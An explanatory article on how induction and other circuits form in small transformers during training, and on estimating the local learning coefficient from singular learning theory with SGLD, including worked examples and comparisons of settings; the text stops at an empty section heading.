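# How transformer circuits form during training: learning coefficients and susceptibilities

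## Induction circuits and how checkpoints show them forming

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, start out random. During training, groups of the network's parts, called circuits, come to perform computations that a person can recognise and describe. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already occurred once in the text. Researchers want to know when such circuits form, in what order, and why. Two measurements from singular learning theory are relevant to these questions. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights, and the susceptibility measures how one part of the network responds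 to a small change in the data. Both are easier to judge when compared with the older way of watching a circuit form, which requires knowing the circuit beforehand.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At every position it gives a probability to each token that might come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over positions and texts. For $n$ texts of $K$ tokens each, with $p_w$ for the predictions of a model with weights $w$,

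$$\ell_n(w) = \frac{-1}{n\,(K-1)}\,\sum_{i,\,k}\,\log p_w\!\left(t^i_{k+1}\mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\right),$$

where $i$ runs over the texts and $k$ over every position that has a next token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training is a long series of small adjustments to $w$ that bring this number down.

A transformer has a vector at each position, called the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the result into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at the current and every earlier position, and attends more to positions whose keys match better. It then adds information from the attended positions to the current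 residual stream. One pair of weight matrices (query and key, or QK) determines where a head attends, and a separate pair (output and value, or OV) determines what information it moves. Most transformers also have MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process each position separately.

A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one step of training. A component is a subset of the weights treated as a unit, usually one attention head or one MLP. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output to see how the predictions change.

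### How the induction circuit works

If a text has "Prior Art" near the top and "Prior" again further down, and each word is one token, a model with an induction circuit will predict "Art" after the second "Prior". This prediction requires two attention heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head. At the position of "Art", it attends one step back to "Prior" and records in the residual stream at "Art" that the previous token was "Prior". The second is the induction head, one layer up. At the second "Prior", its query matches keys at positions preceded by "Prior". Those keys are computed from the previous-token head's records, so the first "Art" matches. The induction head attends there and copies the token's identity, which raises the logit of "Art" as the next token.

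A single layer cannot implement this rule, because a head computes its attention from the two positions it compares, and without an earlier head's output the position of "Art" contains no information about "Prior". The rule also works for tokens that have never appeared next to each other before, unlike a memorised table of phrases. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

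The two-head description is almost exact for the previous-token head and covers roughly three quarters of what the induction head does. Redwood Research, a laboratory that replicated the finding, tested it by replacing each head's real attention scores with idealised ones. With exact previous-token attention in the first head, the model recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head would have made. A simple idealisation of the induction head, which attended only to the first token of the text and to exact matches, recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. Some models may also produce the same behaviour by a second route. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of heads that find the earlier "Prior", pick up its position, and shift attention one place forward. That route needs position information in the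 residual stream, which their own models lacked.

### Bigrams, multigrams and brackets

Induction is a fairly sophisticated skill that models learn late. Much of what a small model learns is memorisation of frequent token sequences. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a model with only bigram statistics predicts the next token from the current one alone. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. With a small vocabulary, for example, "Linux" is the 3-gram "L", "in", "ux". A skip n-gram has gaps, as in "prevent … from". A multigram is any common sequence of tokens, with or without gaps.

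Bracket patterns are a special case in which the model has to close something that the text opened earlier. They are also called Dyck patterns, after the formal languages of correctly nested brackets. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines the class broadly, including parentheses, quotation marks, Markdown asterisks, "neither … nor", and "Why" followed later by a question mark.

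These patterns require different parts of the model. The embedding and unembedding matrices can handle bigrams without attention, and a single head can store three-token patterns with a gap. Longer multigrams and nested brackets may need heads in two layers to work together, as induction always does in a standard transformer.

### The small model that most of the research shares

Nearly all the detailed work concerns one small network. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Earlier researchers had first analyzed induction circuits in this architecture. The network has 3,355,016 weights. A one-layer version has 263,680 fewer, so each head has about 33,000 weights. Most of the remaining weights are in the two matrices that map between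 the 5,000-token vocabulary and the 256-dimensional residual stream. The training data was a filtered part of the Pile, a large public collection of English text and code. Training ran for 50,000 steps over about 5 billion tokens, in contexts of 1,024 tokens, and took about six hours on one GPU. Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints, one every ten steps, but used every tenth checkpoint for most of their analysis.

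The model is small enough to make thousands of measurements practical, but it has no MLPs and only a tenth of the usual vocabulary, which limits what anyone can conclude about working language models. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the reduced vocabulary makes the early bigram phase more prominent, because each bigram occurs more often.

Wang and colleagues studied the same architecture and labelled each head by layer and number, counting both from 0, so head 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. (Hoogland and colleagues count from 1 and call it 2:7.) In Wang and colleagues' labelling, the previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4, the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7, and 0:5 attends to the current token. The other eleven are multigram heads, and three of those, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, specialise somewhat in brackets.

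Wang and colleagues sorted the heads this way by ablating one at a time and collecting the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 text samples, whose loss rose most. A program then checked each token against the templates for induction, brackets, skip n-grams and n-grams, in that order. They labelled each head with the pattern that explained the largest share of its tokens, even where that share was small. Brackets accounted for 98% of the tokens for head 1:5 but only 23.4% for head 0:7, so the label for 0:7 rests largely on the manual inspection that followed.

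### Scores for a checkpoint

Researchers can compute a score at each checkpoint and plot it against training time. Two common scores measure attention directly. The previous-token matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the token just before the current one. Hoogland and colleagues computed it on 10,000 random sequences so that ordinary phrases could not influence it. The prefix-matching score uses sequences in which a token A, followed by B, appears again later. It is the average attention that a head at the second A gives to B, the token an induction head would attend to. The appendix to Hoogland and colleagues' paper names the first A as the target, which does not fit the mechanism and appears to be an error in the description.

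Other scores use only the model's predictions. The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means the extra context improves the model's predictions more. Two scores measure simpler skills. The bigram score is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the bigram frequencies in the training data. The n-gram score compares the loss on the last token of common n-grams with the loss at the same position in ordinary text.

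A composition score needs no text at all, since it comes from the weights. For an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, the version relevant to induction is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is the matrix for what the earlier head writes, $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ is the matrix for what the later head matches, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when the later head's keys read from the directions in which the earlier head writes. In the 3-million-parameter model the future members of the induction circuit began to compose in this sense before Hoogland and colleagues could measure any induction in the attention patterns or the output. A score on weights can therefore move well ahead of a score on behaviour.

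Interventions give stronger evidence than any of these, but their results depend a good deal on the procedure. The experimenter can replace a head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts (mean ablation), and can either let later heads' attention patterns change in response or hold them fixed. Olsson and colleagues mostly held them fixed. They recorded all attention patterns in a first run, then forced those patterns on a second run in which one head's output was set to zero. This procedure understates a previous-token head's importance to induction, because the head contributes to induction only through the induction head's attention pattern, which is held fixed.

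Path patching is more selective because it changes one component's output only where a chosen later component receives it as input. Wang and colleagues used it after training to cut the input from the layer 0 multigram heads to the bracket head 1:5. This raised the loss on nested brackets but barely changed it on unnested ones. Ablating 1:5 itself raised the loss on both, so only path patching isolated the cooperation between layers.

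### The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues found

Interest in when circuits form goes back largely to Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models up to one with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the benefit of context jumped early in training. Later tokens were at first less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than early ones, but between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens the gap grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply over the same period. The loss curve also had a visible bump, the only part of training where it was not convex.

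Changes in the models' predictions of individual tokens are also consistent with induction. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models got much better at finishing "Dursley" once the name had occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" and induction now favoured that name.

Co-occurrence alone leaves room for a common cause. Perhaps the models learn at this point to combine layers in general, and induction heads are one product among several. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and tried to get past it by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models each head could blend a position's key with the key of the position before,

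$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

with a trainable $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ squashes to between 0 and 1. The blending does the previous-token head's job for free, so one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the abrupt change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

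The strongest evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning came from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score above. For small models with MLPs, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence that these heads supply most of it only "medium", because attention and MLPs can interact in ways that removing one head does not separate. The paper reported no ablations for the large models and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each, so it could show less precisely that two changes happened at the same time. The evidence for large models is therefore correlation and analogy with the small ones. It is well supported that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning in large models, but in 2022 the paper presented the claim that they account for most of it as a hypothesis.

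### What the scores cannot find

Each of these scores is useful only if someone has already described the behaviour or the circuit. Prefix matching is designed to detect induction heads, so a researcher who had never heard of induction would have no reason to compute it. In the 3-million-parameter model, the two attention scores identify four of the sixteen heads but provide little information about the eleven multigram heads. Composition scores and path patching require a choice of which pairs of heads to examine. Ablation requires less prior knowledge, because anyone can remove a head and measure the change in loss, but explaining the head's function from that change still requires a list of known patterns. For example, Olsson and colleagues had no explanation for one head in their six-layer attention-only model. It developed late in training and was not an induction head, but removing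 it had an effect similar to reversing the abrupt change.

The in-context learning score is broader, but it can also miss large changes inside a network. It was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, and it barely changed after the early jump, although the models kept improving at every position.

Hoogland and colleagues gave this dependence on prior knowledge as a reason to track the geometry of the loss, meaning how the loss changes when the weights move slightly away from a checkpoint. This geometry is defined for any model and any circuit, known or not. It can show that something in the network has changed, but the older tools are still needed to find out what.

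## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how much the weights can change near a minimum of the loss without raising the loss much. A trained network usually has many nearby weight settings that predict almost equally well. The volume of those settings shrinks as the permitted loss approaches the minimum, and λ is the exponent that determines how fast.

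### Volume near a minimum

Let $\ell(w)$ be the loss averaged over the whole data distribution rather than a finite sample. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum and $B$ a small ball around it in which no weights have lower loss. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the volume of nearby low-loss weights is

$$V(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{vol}\{\,w\in B : \ell(w)\le \ell(w^*)+\varepsilon\,\}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero this volume follows the law

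$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, λ is the LLC and $m$, a positive whole number, is the multiplicity. When $m=1$ the logarithm drops out, and halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by about $2^{\lambda}$. With λ = 1/2 that is a factor of 1.41, and with λ = 10 it is 1,024. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate: the weights can vary more without changing the loss.

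Watanabe established this law for the whole weight space in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). His coefficient depends only on the model and the data, so it is the same for every checkpoint of a training run. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricts the volume to a ball around one minimum, which gives each trained network its own value. A mid-training checkpoint is seldom at a minimum, so estimating λ there raises further problems.

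### Five losses worked by hand

For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the condition $w^2\le\varepsilon$ holds between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the exponent λ is 1/2. A steeper loss such as $100w^2$ makes the interval ten times shorter at every $\varepsilon$, but the exponent is still 1/2.

With loss $w^4$, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so λ = 1/4. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$ its length is 0.2, compared with 0.02 for $w^2$. The weight still affects the loss, but the loss is so flat near the minimum that it constrains the weight only loosely. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing to λ.

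For two weights $u$ and $v$ with loss $u^2+v^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, and λ = 1. Each independent constraint contributes 1/2 to λ. If the loss were $u^2$ alone, $v$ would not affect the loss, so the region would be a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and λ would fall to 1/2.

The loss $(u+v)^2$ also gives 1/2, for a different reason. Changing either weight alone raises the loss, but a rise in $u$ can cancel a fall in $v$, so the low-loss region is a strip of width $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ along the line $v=-u$. The two redundant weights together therefore have the same coefficient as a single weight. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that each weight also has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is frozen. The coefficients of a model's parts therefore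 need not add up to the coefficient of the whole model.

The loss $u^2v^2$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region $|uv|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ has area

$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

At the centre of the cross, then, λ = 1/2 and $m=2$. Anywhere else on the cross, only one weight is constrained, so λ is still 1/2 but $m=1$. The logarithm comes from the extra area near the crossing. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ the area is about 0.032, roughly eight times that of the strip for $u^2$ in the same square. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides it by about 1.35, compared with 1.41 for the strip.

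Ji and colleagues give a small computation with this geometry. Its output is $a+b-ab$, which equals 1 when $a=b=1$. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0, so each weight is a backup for the other. With $u=a-1$ and $v=b-1$, the output is $1-uv$ and its squared error is $u^2v^2$. The error stays at zero when only one weight moves away from 1, so varying the weights one at a time would reveal no constraint.

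Watanabe's general method reduces every case to a product of powers like this last one. A theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka guarantees new coordinates in which the loss above its minimum is a product of factors $u_j^{2k_j}$, while the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by factors $u_j^{h_j}$. Then

$$\lambda=\min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

taken over all the coordinate patches that the change requires, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach the minimum. In $u^2v^2$ both coordinates give 1/2, hence $m=2$. For $u^2+v^2$, substituting $v=ut$ turns the loss into $u^2(1+t^2)$ and multiplies areas by $|u|$, so $\lambda=(1+1)/2=1$, as the disc already showed. The formula also explains why λ is always a rational number.

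### Why networks fall below half the parameter count

Suppose the data determine all $d$ weights of a model. The loss then curves upwards in every direction from its minimum, and with suitable axes the increase is $\sum_j a_j w_j^2$ to leading order. The region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum is approximately an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sqrt{\varepsilon/a_j}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so λ = $d/2$.

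Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how steeply the predictions change as the weights move. Neural networks fail both conditions, so they are singular.

Part of the failure comes from the architecture. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that an attention head uses its output and value matrices only through their product. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two therefore leaves the head unchanged, and the same holds for the query and key matrices. In the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model, whose heads have width 32, each such pair has $32^2=1{,}024$ free directions. With two pairs per head and sixteen heads, the total is 32,768,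 which puts λ at least half that number, 16,384, below the regular value of about 1.68 million. This reduction is only about 1% and stays essentially constant through training.

The remaining degeneracy depends on what the network has learned. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of it in simple networks. A layer's activations may be linearly dependent, and the gradients that reach it from later layers may be too. In networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, several neurons may switch on for the same data.

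In a toy network, λ rises as the model learns more. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, using 12 weights and 6 biases, so λ would be 9 if the data fixed all 18 parameters. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports exact values of λ for several of the network's solutions. When the six weight vectors form a hexagon, λ is 8.5, because rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss. When the network represents only five inputs, as a pentagon, two weights and one bias are free in addition to the rotation, and λ is 7. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 and raises λ by 1.5, while the parameter count stays at 18.

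### What the Hessian misses

The usual way to describe a minimum is through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace adds up the curvatures in all directions, and its rank counts the directions that have any curvature. For the worked examples, and for one further loss from Lau and colleagues, the values at the origin are these:

| Loss | λ | m | Hessian trace | Half the Hessian rank |
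|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $u^2+v^2$ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $u^2v^4$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The trace is 4 for both $u^2+v^2$ and $(u+v)^2$, although the first has twice the λ of the second. Multiplying a loss by 100 also multiplies its trace by 100 but doesn't change λ, which is why Hoogland and colleagues warn against picturing λ as the breadth of a basin. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix can change the trace too, even though the network computes the same function. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter $c$ but not the exponent.

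The rank of the Hessian comes closer to measuring λ. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that λ is at least half this rank at any local minimum of an analytic loss. λ equals half the rank when the loss is locally a sum of squares. Otherwise it can be much larger, because the rank omits directions in which the loss rises as $w^4$ as well as those in which it never rises.

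The coefficient λ is also at most half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that λ equals this upper bound in deep linear networks, which stack layers without any nonlinearity. For $w^4$, the lower bound is 0, the upper bound is 1/2, and λ is 1/4.

The difference also appears in measurements. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer on synthetic linear regression problems and compared its estimated LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. For part of training, the LLC rose while the curvature fell. Only one of the four stage boundaries visible in the LLC curve also appeared in the Hessian statistics. Because they had used the LLC to define those boundaries, the comparison shows that the two quantities differ, but it does not by itself show that the LLC is the better guide to development.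 The comparison also omitted the Hessian's rank, which is the Hessian statistic closest to λ.

### Reading λ as complexity

A low-loss region takes more information to locate when it occupies a smaller share of the ball. The number of bits required is $-\log_2\left(V(\varepsilon)/\operatorname{vol}B\right)$, which for $m=1$ grows as $\lambda\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Halving the tolerated error therefore adds about λ bits. For each halving, a regular model needs half a bit more per weight, while a degenerate one needs less because some of its weights require little or no precision. Lau and colleagues call λ a measure of model complexity in this sense.

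Model selection in statistics supports the same reading. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, penalises a model in proportion to its number of parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that for singular models, Watanabe's theory replaces that number with 2λ. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) recount in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that λ divided by the number of samples is also the leading term of the error on new data in Bayesian learning.

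The support is weaker outside Bayesian learning. Muta and Imaizumi bound the number of distinguishable loss functions near a global minimum by an expression with 2λ as its exponent and no explicit parameter count. The bound holds only down to a certain resolution, and the proof assumes that the model can match the best possible predictor, which may well not be true of language models trained on real text.

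The complexity in question is also relative to the way a model uses its weights. Joar Skalse, a critic of singular learning theory, had objected that a bias towards low λ would not by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions. Lau and colleagues accept the point and illustrate it with a one-weight model,

$$f(x,w)=w^8 f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. Near $w=1$, where the model computes $f_1$, the squared error is quadratic and λ = 1/2. Near $w=0$, where it computes the lookup table, the error grows as $w^{16}$ and λ is only 1/16. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues regard the model as contrived, since a network's weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, and they suspect that λ may say more about simplicity in real networks. They have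 not shown this.

The definition of λ takes $\varepsilon$ all the way to zero, but any measurement on a real network uses a finite tolerance, so it gives an effective λ at that scale, which can differ from λ itself. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with a small $c$. Here λ is 1/2, since the quadratic term dominates close enough to the minimum. But the two terms are equal at $w=c$, so at any tolerance well above $c^4$ the volume scales as it would for $w^4$, with an exponent of 1/4. (The paper prints the crossover as $c^{1/4}$, apparently by mistake.) With $c=0.1$, the change comes at a loss of around 0.0001.

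### Function and importance

Two networks can have the same λ and do different things. In Chen and colleagues' list, the hexagon and a variant of the pentagon labelled 5+ both have a λ of exactly 8.5, but their losses are 0.048 and 0.062. A rise in λ from 7 to 8.5 is therefore not enough to tell which one a network has reached. Networks in the same low-loss region may also compute different functions. If a network has not reached the best possible loss, changing its weights can improve its predictions on some texts and worsen them on others while leaving the average loss the same. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much the altered network's outputs differ from the original's, instead of its training loss. Under this stricter test, λ is the same or higher.

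Nor does λ indicate how much the output depends on a component. Ji and colleagues show this with a model that has one weight $\theta$, trained to the value 1, and whose output follows a normal distribution with mean $s\theta$ and variance 1. The divergence from the trained model's predictions is

$$K(\theta)=\tfrac12 s^2(\theta-1)^2,$$

which is quadratic for every positive scale $s$, so λ is always 1/2. Ablating the weight, by setting $\theta$ to zero, changes the predictions by $s^2/2$. That is 0.005 nats when $s=0.1$ and 50 nats when $s=10$. A ranking of components by λ alone could put one with almost no influence level with one that the predictions depend on.

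## Estimating the learning coefficient of a checkpoint

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a trained transformer, because Hironaka's change of coordinates is intractable for a loss with millions of weights. Measuring the low-loss volume with random test points doesn't work either, since hardly any of them would land in it. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator that draws weights from a probability distribution concentrated near the checkpoint and records how much higher the loss is, on average, at those weights than at the checkpoint.

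### From the posterior to the localized posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is a probability distribution over a model's weights that takes the data into account. It multiplies a prior $\varphi(w)$, the distribution assumed before any data, by the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to the data. For $n$ independent samples with average loss $\ell_n(w)$, that probability is $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$, so

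$$p(w)\;\propto\;\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\ell_n(w)}.$$

This distribution covers the whole weight space, and a study of one checkpoint $w^*$ needs only its surroundings. The localized posterior therefore uses a bell-shaped prior centred on the checkpoint:

$$p(w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The inverse temperature β sets how heavily each sample counts, so β = 2 counts every sample twice. Since $n$ and β appear only as a product, $n\beta$ acts as a single setting. Raising it favours low loss more strongly. The localization strength γ pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. If the loss were flat, each weight would vary around its checkpoint value with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, or 0.1 when γ = 100.

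Text does not quite fit this scheme, because the next-token loss averages over overlapping stretches of the same text, which are not independent samples. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues checked whether this matters in their regression transformer in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 paper. Learning coefficient estimates based on a proper likelihood put the checkpoints in the same order as those based on the usual loss and had nearly the same values, except at the last checkpoint, where the usual loss gave a higher estimate.

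### The estimator

The estimate is the average rise in loss over the draws, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(w)\right]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where the expectation is over the localized posterior.

The factor $n\beta$ follows from the volume law. With multiplicity 1, the volume of weights whose loss is within $x$ of the minimum grows as $x^\lambda$, so the volume with an excess loss of about $x$ is proportional to $x^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta x}$. The average excess loss is then

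$$\frac{\int_0^\infty x\cdot x^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta x}\,dx}{\int_0^\infty x^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta x}\,dx}=\frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

and multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers λ. This calculation leaves out γ and the difference between $\ell_n$ and the loss on the whole data distribution. It also assumes that the volume law already holds at the losses that the draws reach, which is safer when $n\beta$ is large and the draws stay close to the minimum.

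Watanabe proved in 2013 that the bias of such an estimate disappears as $n$ grows if β is a constant divided by $\log n$. His theorem requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum and the neighbourhood to be bounded. The usual estimator uses a Gaussian pull towards $w^*$, which sets no hard boundary, so the theorem does not cover it, as *From Global to Local* acknowledges.

Lau and colleagues used β = $1/\log n$. With a large dataset this makes $n\beta$ very large, so the sampler has to take tiny steps and the gradient outweighs the random noise needed for exploring. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced $n$ with the batch size $m$ and set $n\beta=m/\log m$, which is 21.7 for batches of 100. For a dataset of a million texts, $n/\log n$ would be about 72,000, so their sampler runs at a temperature more than 3,000 times higher than under the theorem's scaling and measures the loss at a much coarser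 scale.

### Drawing the weights

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws weights from the localized posterior by taking noisy gradient steps. A chain starts at the checkpoint, and each step changes the weights to

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t .$$

Here ε is the step size, $\ell_m$ is the loss on a fresh batch of $m$ texts, and $\eta_t$ is a vector of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling. (The version of this step printed in Hoogland and colleagues' appendix has the opposite sign and γ/2 in place of γ, which does not match the posterior they state. If their code also used γ/2, the effective localization was half the published value.)

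Each step already computes a batch loss to get its gradient, so Hoogland and colleagues record that loss instead of evaluating the full dataset. The experimenter can discard the first part of each chain, called the burn-in, because those weights are still close to the starting point. The average of the remaining losses, taken over steps and over several independent chains, estimates the expectation in the formula. The same draws can also supply the averages needed for susceptibilities.

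The two papers on the 3-million-parameter language model used somewhat different settings. The regression transformer, which has about 50,000 weights, needed much longer chains.

| Setting | Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | Language model, Wang and colleagues | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Burn-in steps | none listed | 0 | 1,000 |
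| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| $n\beta$ | 21.7 | 30 | 66.7 |
| Localization γ | 100 | 200 | 13.3 |

For the one-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues tripled both ε and γ. Wang and colleagues ran their estimates with devinterp, a public code library by Stan van Wingerden and colleagues (2024).

### A quadratic loss worked through

If the loss near the checkpoint is quadratic, the estimate has an exact formula, which shows what the settings do to it. With suitable axes, let $u_i$ be the displacement along direction $i$ and $\mu_i$ the curvature there, so that the loss rises by $\frac12\sum_i\mu_iu_i^2$. The localized posterior becomes

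$$\exp\Big\{-\tfrac12\sum_i(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)\,u_i^2\Big\},$$

which makes each $u_i$ an independent normal variable with variance $1/(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)$. Direction $i$ therefore adds $\frac12\mu_i/(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)$ to the average loss. Multiplying by $n\beta$ and summing gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

Ji and colleagues use this formula too, and identify it as half the effective number of well-determined parameters, which David MacKay introduced in 1992.

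Three weights with curvatures 1, 0.1 and 0.001 have a true λ of 1.5, or 1/2 each. With $n\beta=1000$ and γ = 100 the estimate is only 0.71. The direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.455 and the one with curvature 0.1 contributes exactly half of its full value, while the flattest one hardly registers. Other settings give other answers for the same loss:

| $n\beta$ | γ | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 0.001 | Estimate |
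|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 1.24 |
| 1000 | 100 | 0.455 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.71 |
| 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.59 |
| 21.7 | 100 | 0.089 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 200 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.07 |

The last three rows use the published settings for the regression transformer and the language model. A direction reaches half of its full contribution when its curvature equals $\gamma/n\beta$. In Hoogland and colleagues' settings, this threshold is 0.2 for the regression transformer and 4.6 for the language model, so the language model's estimate largely excludes weakly constrained directions, which contribute fully to λ as defined.

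The estimate depends on the scale of the loss and of the weights, although λ does not. Multiplying the loss by 10 has the same effect on the formula as multiplying $n\beta$ by 10. Scaling up a head's value matrix and scaling down its output matrix by the same factor changes the curvatures, but γ still penalises raw distance. Ji and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix.

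When γ is much larger than every $n\beta\mu_i$, the formula reduces to

$$\hat\lambda\approx\frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\sum_i\mu_i .$$

The sum is the trace of the Hessian, the statistic that λ was supposed to improve on. A strongly localized estimate may therefore be little more than a rescaled trace. The regression transformer's estimates evidently reflect more than the trace, since they rose for part of training while the trace fell, but they also used much weaker localization than the language model's.

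The draws in the language model also perform much worse than the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues' estimates for it are of the order of 100. By the estimator's definition, an estimate of 100 with $n\beta=21.7$ means that the average loss over the draws is 4.6 nats above the checkpoint's. Guessing uniformly among 5,000 tokens gives a loss of only 8.5 nats, so the typical draw is a badly damaged model. (Ji and colleagues found that SGLD likewise moved the weights of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, too far.) The estimate still depends on the shape of the loss, but over a wide region rather than in the limit of vanishing tolerance that defines λ.

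### Checkpoints that are not minima

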